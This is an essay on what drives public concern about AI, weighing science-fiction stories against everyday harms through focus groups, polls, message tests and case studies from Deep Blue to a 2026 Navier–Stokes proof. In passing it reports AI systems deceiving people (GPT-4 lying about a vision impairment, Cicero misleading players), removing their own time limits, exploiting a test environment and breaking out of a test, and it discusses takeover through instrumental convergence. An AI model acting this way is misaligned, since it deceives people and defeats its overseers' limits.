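British scientists and officials in the early 2000s often blamed fiction for public resistance to new technology. They complained that talk of "Frankenstein foods" had turned people against genetically modified (GM) crops, and feared that "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves endlessly, would do the same to nanotechnology. Hughes and Kitzinger, media researchers at Cardiff University, compared this claim with what 133 people in England and Wales said in 20 focus groups (*Science fiction fears?*, 2008). Half the groups began with GM crops and half with stem cell research and cloning. Most then discussed the other technologies, including nanotechnology.

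Nanotechnology worried the groups least and GM crops worried them most, the opposite of what we would expect if fiction were to blame. Many participants knew of nanotechnology only from *Star Trek* or *Fantastic Voyage*, and 26 per cent of British newspaper articles about it over six months mentioned fiction, compared with 9 per cent of articles about GM crops. When the researchers asked for fiction about modified plants, some groups could think of none. Others offered *The Day of the Triffids* or, with some laughter, *Jack and the Beanstalk*. One participant thought the Triffids missed the point and said the frightening part was a multinational company making money from a crop that needs the company's own chemicals.

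*Media Discourses and Framing of Risk* (Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock, 2008), a report on the same project, found that people cared more about who was developing a technology, and why, than about how it worked. Participants thought that companies and the government were forcing GM food on them for profit, and they remembered BSE. They saw stem cell research as part of medicine and the health service, and patients could refuse it. Some called both technologies unnatural, but usually held this against only GM crops.

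Hughes and Kitzinger concluded that talk of "science fiction induced" fear lets commentators "sidestep" the questions people want answered. For example, someone asks who will own the seeds and whether shops will label the food. An official hears the word "Frankenstein", assumes the person misunderstands biology, and explains genes instead of answering. Kitzinger developed the argument in a 2010 article and called this use of fiction the "sci-fi alibi". The same thing can happen when someone objects to automated hiring and is told that AI is nothing like *The Terminator*.

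The focus groups are good evidence that people can object strongly to a technology without drawing on a fictional story. They are weaker evidence about what causes concern in general, since they covered only three technologies, which differed in many ways. For example, people ate GM food, or feared they did, whereas many could not say what nanotechnology was. Fiction also played some part. About half the groups mentioned Frankenstein unprompted, though often only in passing. One group had never heard of stem cell research and took its whole idea of cloning from films. A group of Muslim women feared that the state would use nanotechnology to watch them. They connected films in which machines recognise people on sight with the suspicion they had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that experience gave them a reason to take the danger seriously.

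Even if the alibi argument is right and officials use talk of science fiction to avoid awkward questions, science fiction may still frighten people.

### Jobs, children and faked videos

Polls about AI and work can test the question better because they show concern rising over time. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026.

| Share of American adults who said that | April 2025 | March 2026 |
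|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| They were concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (employed adults only) | 21% | 30% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| The people leading AI do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

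Losing a job to AI has almost nothing in common with the rogue-machine story, because the programs do what employers bought them to do and don't have to escape or rebel. The rise also came before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, so the breach cannot explain it, though it might explain the polls of September 2026. This looks like a rise in concern that doesn't fit the rogue-machine story, so it counts directly against the claim that concern depends on that story.

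Expecting fewer jobs is a prediction, and a retired person might make it without worrying. The question about people's own jobs comes closer to measuring worry, and there the trend is less steady: 24 per cent were concerned in May 2023, 21 per cent in April 2025 and 30 per cent in March 2026. Most of the 70 per cent who expect AI to reduce jobs do not expect to lose their own, so the harm view has to include harm to children, neighbours and the country as well as to oneself.

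Knowing more about AI did not reassure people. Americans born between 1997 and 2008 were the most likely to say they knew a good amount or a great deal about it, and 81 per cent of them expected fewer jobs. For a 22-year-old looking for a first job, the prospect of fewer jobs is a more immediate reason to worry than The Terminator.

Quinnipiac University found other worries that have little to do with machine rebellion. Forty-two per cent were not confident that they could tell a real video from an AI fake, and 28 per cent had shared a video before finding out that AI had made it. Thirty-eight per cent wanted the government to ban AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements, and 45 per cent wanted it to make advertisers disclose them. People opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65 to 24 per cent. Most of the opponents cited electricity costs and water use, but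 the pollsters had offered them a list of three reasons that did not include rogue machines.

YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about technology in general in February and March 2026. Large majorities were concerned about its effects on misinformation (84 per cent), privacy (83 per cent) and children's development (79 per cent), while 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That is still a large share, but the everyday worries were about twice as common. Artists' complaints about image generators are also everyday worries, mostly about pay and copying.

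People who use chatbots also write about losing control, but often in ways that don't resemble film plots. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had tried repeatedly to "reach a human" and feared a future at the "mercy of apathetic AI agents". This user was afraid of indifferent machines, and of organisations that leave customers to deal with them, rather than of a machine as committed to its mission as HAL. Other posts in the study raised the more familiar fear that people are creating something far more intelligent than themselves.

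### Everyday harms against extinction

All these polls let people agree with as many worries as they liked, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, made people choose between them. The researchers work in campaigning and policy, and want the public to press for regulation of AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity). In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind.

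Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, because the theme came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This fits the view that people respond to harm they can picture happening to themselves or their families. But the result depends heavily on how concern is measured. When people only have to agree that they are concerned, about as many worry about losing control of AI as about losing jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and 57 per cent were worried about jobs in a five-country survey that the team also used. Concern about extinction, which is not the same as losing control,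 was well below both, at 41 per cent in YouGov's figure for the end of the human race.

The test is limited evidence against the power of stories. A one-line warning about extinction need not include a named machine, a refusal or an escape, so it may not remind people of *The Terminator* at all. Forced choices show which message people prefer but don't measure how much each one worries them. Picking a message in a survey is also different from signing a petition. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

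Internet searches are closer to behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and 2025, even after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public warning in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025. They then rose, along with a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and a lawsuit over it. Searches are a crude measure, since some people were probably just following the news, but news of Raine's death and the lawsuit seems to have raised interest in regulation more than years of warnings about extinction did.

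### How wide is a story?

Someone who believes that concern needs a story can reply that these worries have old stories too. In *R.U.R.*, human workers attack the robots that have taken their jobs, well before the robots revolt. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor gives a robot the face of Maria, a woman whom the workers trust, and it talks them into a riot. The robot is very close to a deepfake, a faked video or recording of a real person. The stories need not be fictional. Participants in the British focus groups kept returning to BSE and to thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. BSE gave them a full script, with roles and an ending, that they could apply to any new product: officials say it is safe, people fall ill, and the officials admit they were wrong. *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (Macnaghten, 2010) even examines the narrative structures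 in people's responses to nanotechnology, which was new to most of them.

The reply is strong, but it changes the claim. The claim is clear if "story" means the rogue-machine story, and the jobs trend is then strong evidence against it. But if "story" means any sequence in which someone does something and someone else suffers, no evidence could refute the claim. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI already imagine such a sequence, in which the company buys the software and then dismisses the staff. Every worry about the future would then contain a story, so we would learn nothing about films, novels or AI from the claim that worry needs one.

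A version between these two could be tested. Its defenders would have to list the stories in advance, perhaps the rebel machine, the replaced worker, the impostor and the official cover-up, and say which events fit each. They would then have to predict that people stay calm about events that fit none of the stories, and that people who don't know a story worry less about the events that match it. Opposition to data centres would be hard for this version to explain, because no well-known story is about computers raising electricity bills. If its defenders added "the greedy company" to the list after seeing the poll, their claim would again be one that no evidence could refute.

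"Harm" can be defined too broadly in the same way. If every worry counts as proof that people saw some harm, the claim that concern comes from harm is true by definition. Slovic's method avoids part of this problem because people rate control, choice and likely deaths separately from how risky they think a hazard is. An experiment could test the harm view by having two groups read about the same AI accident, with the same damage and the same company at fault, but adding a machine that refused an order to one group's version. If that group became more worried than the other, the harm view would be wrong, or at least incomplete.

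## The view that a familiar story makes danger easier to dismiss

People who read that a machine refused an order might become less worried than people who read about the same accident without that detail. They might recognise the plot, picture Arnold Schwarzenegger, and stop taking the report seriously. On this view, resemblance to a film works against concern. With C for a rise in concern and F for fit, as before, the claim is

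P(C | F) < P(C | no F), other things being equal

People who hold this view can accept that films attract attention to AI, but they think the films make the danger hard to believe. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this argument on a podcast in March 2021, in an exchange quoted by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The host played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether this was for real. Piper answered that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone who pictures robots with guns and a lone time traveller will think the whole subject ridiculous.

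### Fiction, the far future and the missing robot

A film can make a danger easier to dismiss in several ways. People may treat the danger as fiction and ignore it. They may accept that it could happen, but only in the distant future, as the Budapest students did with film disasters. Or they may expect a robot, see none, and conclude that nothing has happened yet, even if a program has already copied a company's passwords.

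Academics also dismiss AI dangers as fiction. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 researchers from computing, the social sciences and the humanities in the summer of 2020, asking which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. *The Terminator* was the most common science-fiction example, followed by HAL. When superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) came up, almost all of them said it belonged in fiction. One scientist called human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction". Another was annoyed by talk of doomed jobs and doomed humans, which they called "absolute nonsense".

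These interviews show that experts use "science fiction" as a reason to dismiss a danger, but they don't show that the films caused the experts' doubts. A computer scientist who already thought superintelligence was technically out of reach would find the phrase a convenient way to say so. The interviews also took place in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so the scientist who said that no system could do "anything like what most humans can do" was describing the machines of that time.

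Critics also dismiss the danger without mentioning films. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how people discuss risk in public, describes critics who want to set aside the risk of extinction or treat it as a distant concern. Its main example is a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper also cites a *Washington Post* article whose sources compared the warnings to a religion.

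Trippenbach and colleagues, whose American respondents ranked extinction messages last, suspect that films are part of the reason. They think killer robots and charismatic heroes leave audiences feeling that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains" and not in a policy debate. But they also offer three explanations that don't involve films. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid takeover feels unrealistic to them. They also engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Any of these could explain the low ranking by itself, so the ranking is weak evidence that films make people dismiss the danger.

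### The dispute over *Terminator* comparisons

Some of the strongest objections to the *Terminator* come from campaigners who think AI could escape human control. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, nuclear weapons and other threats. She says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She thinks the Terminator leads people to imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems have no malevolence. The institute has since sponsored competitions for more hopeful stories. One winning television script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until a murder shakes their confidence in it.

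Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, made the same complaint to the writer Sam Harris in 2018. He said people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Harris called the idea that machines would spontaneously turn malicious a "cartoon fear" that nobody serious holds.

skluug replies that the film contains no such malice. In *The Terminator*, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. Researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to remove whatever could stop it from reaching that goal, including the people who can switch it off. It does not have to hate them. If this is what campaigners fear, then their fear closely resembles the film.

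The essay also argues that denying the resemblance misleads people. Both *The Terminator* and the real worry rest on the idea that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. Someone who asks whether AI is like the film is asking about machines that wipe out humanity, not about time travel. If a campaigner says no and then describes such machines, the listener will wonder whether the campaigner is hiding something. skluug also thinks the denial is dishonest, because campaigners choose it to avoid sounding silly, not because it is true.

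skluug admits that the film gets some things wrong. Its war is a roughly fair fight, whereas a machine far cleverer than people would probably win easily. Some researchers also expect a disaster to come about differently, for example through many systems that gradually gain control of money, institutions and armies. On the main point of the plot, though, skluug is right and Harris is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's own open letter of March 2023 warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". A reader who thinks of Skynet on reading that has not misunderstood it.

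But an accurate comparison can still make an audience laugh, and neither side offers much evidence about how audiences react. Javorsky relies on her memory of press coverage rather than a count of articles, and she does not show that readers of those articles worried less. skluug says they have "zero relevant expertise" and reports no test either. A test could compare people who are told that the danger is like *The Terminator* with people who are told that it is nothing like the film.

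A spectacular film about a danger need not stop people from acting on it. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. Astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and the search for dangerous asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with affecting opinion and policy. But in both cases, audiences could connect the film to something real. Audiences for the asteroid films had seen the comet in the news, and audiences for *The Day After* knew about Hiroshima or remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Ord doubted that the success with asteroids would carry over to other catastrophes. If a real precedent makes the difference, a film about rogue machines would have seemed sillier in 2018 than it does now that a real system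 has broken out of a test.

### Human-like machines and the software already in use

Campaigners such as Javorsky fear that the films make extinction look silly. The media scholars Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024) have nearly the opposite complaint in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, that stories of human-like machines get far too much attention. They call these strong narratives, meaning any account, in fiction or the news, that gives AI human or superhuman faculties. Weak narratives are about existing systems built for particular tasks, such as translation software or voice assistants. The names come from the older distinction between strong and weak AI and don't refer to how persuasive a story is.

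One of their examples is LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer who was testing it for hateful language, became convinced that it was sentient. He compared it to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Google rejected the claim and fired him, but the press debated it for weeks. According to Bory and colleagues, commentators still judged later chatbots against human intelligence and treated any shortfall as a failure, even while people were using the programs at work. The scholars fear that such debates leave too little attention for biased decisions, faked images and the copying of artists' work.

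Chubb and colleagues asked their interviewees what else stories about AI leave out. One said that much useful AI works in factories, farms and postal sorting, where neither storytellers nor most of the public spend their time. Several said that films rarely show a machine's designers and operators, which makes the machine look solely responsible. One scientist thought HAL killed because somebody had specified its goals badly, ranking the mission above the lives of the crew. A viewer used to these films might blame "the computer" for refusing a loan and forget that the bank set its rules.

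Neither paper measured what the public thinks. Bory and colleagues present a conceptual framework with no new data, and Chubb and colleagues asked experts what they believed the public had picked up. The most detailed policy evidence in *Strong and weak AI narratives* counts against this view. The paper finds that politicians talk grandly about AI in speeches and strategies, but that the rules they then write mostly concern existing systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, treats certain uses in biometrics, education, public services and border control as high-risk, and its list of risks does not clearly refer to human-like machines. Legislators can evidently hear a lot about superintelligence and still regulate ordinary software, although the talk may have delayed them.

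The claim that extinction stories distract individuals is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi report three online experiments from 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

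Three groups of participants read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

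The extinction headlines made extinction seem more credible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of present harms, where a negative number would be evidence that the headlines distract people from those harms.

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
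|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 stayed clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely. They rated the two about equally serious if they happened.

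These results are evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They do not settle whether discussion of extinction displaces discussion of those harms in newspapers and parliaments, because the ratings measure what people agree with, not what they prioritize. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, quotes Hoes as saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

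The experiments also leave open whether resemblance to a film makes people dismiss the danger of extinction. Reading about extinction raised participants' concern, which counts against the view that people find the subject unbelievable. But they read serious newspaper text without a picture of the Terminator, and the picture is what Javorsky complains about. Researchers themselves sometimes refer to the danger as fiction. When Hoes announced the results on social media, the post said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding but calls that phrase "totally inappropriate".

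### Warning signs that people explain away

Two well-known essays predict that people will not be alarmed even when there are real signs of danger. Both help explain how films might affect public alarm, though neither essay's argument depends on films.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on an experiment in which students sat in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone acted 75 per cent of the time. Students in groups were much less likely to act, and Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish held them back, rather than doubt about the smoke. In a passage that a blog reprinted as *What's a fire alarm for?*, he points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so people can leave without looking foolish. The essay applies this to artificial general intelligence, which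 is AI that can do most of what people can do.

Yudkowsky argued that no event would do the same for general AI. People would therefore have to act without a signal or, in a line that MIRI, his research institute, quoted in its *October 2017 Newsletter*, "not act until it's too late to help much". Films could serve as a kind of alarm, since nearly everyone would recognize a machine that resists shutdown as a sign of danger. Or they could add to the embarrassment, because the first person to mention Skynet in a meeting risks looking like a crank. The smoke experiment supports Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment, but it cannot show which of these effects is larger.

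Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, made a related argument in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), which begins with two incidents. In the first, a program built by the Japanese company Sakana to carry out small computing studies and write them up as papers ran out of time, so it edited its own code to remove the limit. In the second, OpenAI tested its model o1, nicknamed Strawberry, by asking it to hack into a protected file, but a mistake in the set-up put the file out of reach. The model used a badly configured part of the testers' system to change the test environment and got the file.

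Each incident has an ordinary explanation. A programmer who looked into the Sakana case noted that its coding tool showed a language model an error and asked for a fix. The error was a timeout, so the model removed the time limit. OpenAI had asked o1 to hack and had not told it to leave the testers' own system alone.

Alexander compares this with the history of claims about machine intelligence. People once said that a computer would need real intelligence to win at chess or hold a conversation. Each time a computer did one of these things, they looked at how it worked and decided that it was only calculating. He thinks the same is happening to danger. He writes that in 2010 people would have taken it as a sign of danger if an AI lied, behaved in ways nobody had planned, or tried to edit its own code or escape a test. By 2024 systems had done all of these in some form, and few people were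 frightened. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", and imagines a future in which everyone knows that AIs try to escape and leaves the problem to the cybersecurity department.

Alexander's argument suggests how a familiar story could lower concern after an event that resembles it. In the films, the machine has goals of its own. Once an engineer explains that a real program was only fixing an error, the program no longer seems to have such goals, and people may conclude that it isn't dangerous either. They would be wrong if it could do the same thing to a hospital's computers. He admits that staying calm may be right in particular cases, since nobody should live in fear because a chatbot invents references. But people who dismiss each case separately never reach a point at which they would worry.

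The alarm over the Hugging Face breach is evidence against the strongest form of his prediction, because an event can evidently still seem scary after a real AI has done something like it. It does not rule out the weaker claim that people notice each further incident less.

Some alarming stories also deserve to be explained away. Amanda Gefter's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) begins with one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker online to solve it and lied to him that it had a vision impairment. One presenter called this "terrifying". Gefter calls the account "wildly misleading" and turns to the transcripts of the test, in which researchers played a part that Harari had left out. She thinks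 tales of machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. A model that acts with its testers' help shows much less of a will of its own, but the lie could still do harm, since a swindler could give a model the same help.

### Frankenstein in September 2026

Politicians and critics used the old stories in other ways in the autumn of 2026. Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts warning about the technology. The following week, in a clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted on 14 September, the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" and compared their request to a Trojan horse.

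Vance also told the companies not to build a "Frankenstein" and then ask for rules (Times of Oman, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). A headline from the Greek outlet Skai.gr (2026) put it more bluntly, telling them to stop if they were building Frankenstein.

Vance's Frankenstein remark puts the makers at fault, as Shelley's novel does, and does not simply dismiss the danger. It begins with an "if", so it commits him to no view on whether there is a monster. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he told Americans they "should not be scared" and rejected calls to slow AI down. But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the country ahead of China, as *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reported. Two weeks earlier, he had spoken of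 "spiritual dark energy" around AI (Lotz, 2026, for Axios).

The Christian broadcaster CBN News presented the remark as a warning about AI in *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026). Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, instead saw a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy.

Others used the same story to argue for regulation. In an article for the technology site TechRadar about American lawmakers who wanted safeguards before the midterm elections, Hale (2026) quoted the line "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". The reasoning is that a maker's fear deserves attention because the maker knows the creature best. A writer for Flux, an online magazine, had earlier drawn the opposite lesson and asked why Dr. Frankenstein was the one holding the pitchfork. One answer was that companies give up less by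 warning of a hypothetical disaster than by paying for the harm they already cause. In the autumn of 2026 the science writer Philip Ball went further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the industry itself had imposed.

These speakers all drew on the Frankenstein story of a maker and a creature but disagreed about whether to believe the maker, so the story did not determine whether they were alarmed or calm. President Donald Trump dismissed the concerns more directly, calling them a "hoax" and describing efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, 2026). Supporters who believed him had a reason to stop worrying that did not come from science fiction.

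## Why game players, scientific tools and image generators raised little fear of rogue machines

Six advances in AI between 1997 and 2026 impressed specialists without much resembling HAL or Skynet. Three involved games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion at chess, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best players of the board game Go, and Meta's Cicero negotiated with other players in Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayals. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. The image generators of 2022 turned written descriptions into pictures. In September 2026 an OpenAI model that the public could not use solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

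None of these systems refused to shut down, broke out of a laboratory or had direct power over anyone's life. If alarm depends on how closely a system fits a familiar story, people should have stayed calm about all six. They mostly did not fear that these machines would turn on their makers, but artists protested against the image generators, and AlphaGo frightened some people in South Korea.

The table applies the five-element checklist. These scores come after the public's reactions, so the reasons matter more than the numbers.

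| System | Fit (0 to 5) | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 1 | It was a single machine with a name. It pursued the goal that IBM gave it, and its engineers could switch it off. |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 1 | It was a single program with a name. It surprised its makers, but only by doing well what they had built it to do. |
| AlphaFold (2020) | 1 | It has a name, though few people knew it. It answers the questions that scientists put to it. |
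| Image generators (2022) | 0 | There were several competing programs, and each drew what its user asked for. |
| Cicero (2022) | 1 or 2 | It was a single program with a name. It misled other players although Meta wanted it to be honest, which some people might count as disobedience. |
| Navier–Stokes solution (2026) | 0 | Thousands of programs, running on a model with no public name, worked on the problem that OpenAI had set. |

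All six fall below the cutoff of three, so they count as leaps without fit. A clear rise in concern after any one of them would be evidence against the strong view.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, becoming the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a six-game match. Lake (1997) explained that IBM's team had prepared for eight years. It had built hardware that could analyse 200 million positions a second, improved how the program evaluated positions, and added more chess knowledge. The finished system played superb chess but could do nothing else.

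Journalists nevertheless treated the match as a defeat for the species. Newsweek's cover story was "The Brain's Last Stand". According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, more than 300 journalists got accreditation, although IBM's press room had space for 90, and they generally wrote of Kasparov as the defender of mankind's honour. In the online magazine Slate, Saletan (1997) ranked twenty reactions from the crudest to the most sophisticated. The first, and the most common, was "Computers are conquering us". The columnist Charles Krauthammer, quoted in Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), wrote of "the terrors to come". He was struck by the second game, in which the machine had "played like a human".

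Deep Blue is a difficult case for the view that alarm needs a familiar story, because it prompted alarmed headlines despite its score of 1. But those headlines drew on another old story. Saletan mentions John Henry, the labourer of American legend who raced a steam drill to prove that people were better and died of exhaustion. The fear in that story is that machines will outdo people and take their work, not that they will develop a will of their own and disobey.

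Writers did mention the films, often to point out what Deep Blue lacked. HAL plays chess in *2001*, so the comparison was easy to make. Lake asked whether Kasparov's defeat meant that a computer like HAL was close and answered, "I don't think so". Saletan mentioned HAL alongside the argument that Deep Blue could not find and repair its own faults. He used *The Terminator* to illustrate Deep Blue's calm under attack. An essay in *Time* about one of the games against Kasparov attributed this calm to arithmetic. Deep Blue had gone to capture a pawn while Kasparov was preparing his final attack, because it had calculated that it would win one move before he did.

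Headlines are poor evidence of what the public felt. A magazine will probably sell more copies with a cover about mankind's last stand than with one about faster chess hardware, and IBM also stood to benefit from the drama. According to Saletan, the company spent about $5 million on the machine and the match, and analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million. IBM's share price reached a record the next day. The coverage shows that a very narrow machine can set off talk of human defeat, but not that ordinary Americans worried more about AI afterwards.

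### AlphaGo in Seoul

Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to win by searching through them at great speed, as Deep Blue did at chess. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering, first from human games and then by playing against itself. In Scientific American, one of its makers said that, unlike a "hand-crafted" program, AlphaGo had "picked up things for itself". In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

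Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, compared newspaper, broadcast and documentary coverage of the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches. IBM and the broadcasters portrayed Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humankind, while DeepMind and the media portrayed AlphaGo as a transparent and not very humanlike system that people could cooperate with fruitfully. This supports Gamson and Modigliani's point that a frame's success depends partly on who promotes it.

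Most Americans knew the rogue-machine story by 2016. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a CBS News survey from that year in which only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Michigan Public's *Computer beats human in Go* (2016) asked whether people should be scared or excited, but mentioned the *Terminator* films only to concede that the match was "not exactly the plot of a prequel".

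South Koreans reacted more strongly. Gizmodo reported that newspapers there ran headlines about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI and the spread of an AI "phobia". The lead Go reporter of a large daily said that many people drank alcohol on the night of the first defeat. *Us vs. Them* (2017) found that 22 people interviewed about the match spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and feared that it might come back as a threat to human existence.

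Of the six cases, AlphaGo is the best evidence that people can fear machines without seeing one disobey. A likely reason for the fear is that AlphaGo publicly defeated an admired champion at a game that people thought needed human intuition. Gizmodo reported that AlphaGo's intuition and creativity concerned people most. Script theory would suggest another explanation, that the interviewees filled in the rest of the plot from films. This seems less likely, because a machine with a name would have to be enough to bring the whole plot to mind. AlphaFold also has a name, and nobody seems to have worried that it would come after them.

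Twenty-two interviews cannot show how many people felt like this. People in China followed the match intensely, but Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as no threat. Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, discussed the match alongside a British survey published the same week, in which 36 per cent of people feared that AI would destroy humanity. Without an earlier figure for comparison, we cannot tell whether AlphaGo affected that figure.

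South Korea's science ministry responded with a strategy to strengthen the country's AI industry, according to the World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* In the South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal*, the economist Park Dae-keun said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" since the match.

There is little sign of lasting dread either. In July 2019 Kelley and colleagues asked 10,005 people in eight countries what feelings AI brought to mind. Only 14 per cent of South Koreans expressed worry, compared with 30 per cent of Americans. The fear of 2016 may have faded, or it may never have spread far beyond Go fans and headline writers. A Korean poll on the "fourth industrial revolution" did find widespread worry about work, according to SGGP's *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs*.

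### Proteins and fluids

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that involves no human opponent. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes from the chain alone, almost as accurately as laboratory methods.

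Most Americans who knew that AI could predict protein structures saw this as progress in medicine. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence* reports a December 2022 survey of 11,004 adults, in which 59 per cent of this group called it a major advance for medical research and 27 per cent a minor one. Among those who knew of image generators, 31 per cent called them a major advance for the visual arts. Hopes for medical AI also existed earlier and outside the United States. Of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed in 2019, 56 per cent expected AI to improve healthcare and 12 per cent expected it to make healthcare worse.

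Pew's result for surgical robots may be more informative than its result for proteins. A surgical robot has a body, a blade and power over a patient's life, so it resembles the machines in films more than AlphaFold does. Yet 56 per cent of people who knew of such robots called them a major advance for medical care. Perhaps AlphaFold would have caused little worry even if it had looked more like a film machine, because people could see what it was for.

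But Pew asked whether each use of AI was an advance, not whether it was frightening, and people can think a weapon is both. The percentages also exclude people who had never heard of the technology. For protein prediction, that group was more than three-quarters of American adults.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), nobody had known for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, by describing a case in which the equations reach a singularity, a point where they stop giving finite answers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked it, by a wide margin, as the most important proof an AI model had yet found. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, programs that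 can carry out long tasks by themselves, and they took 88 hours.

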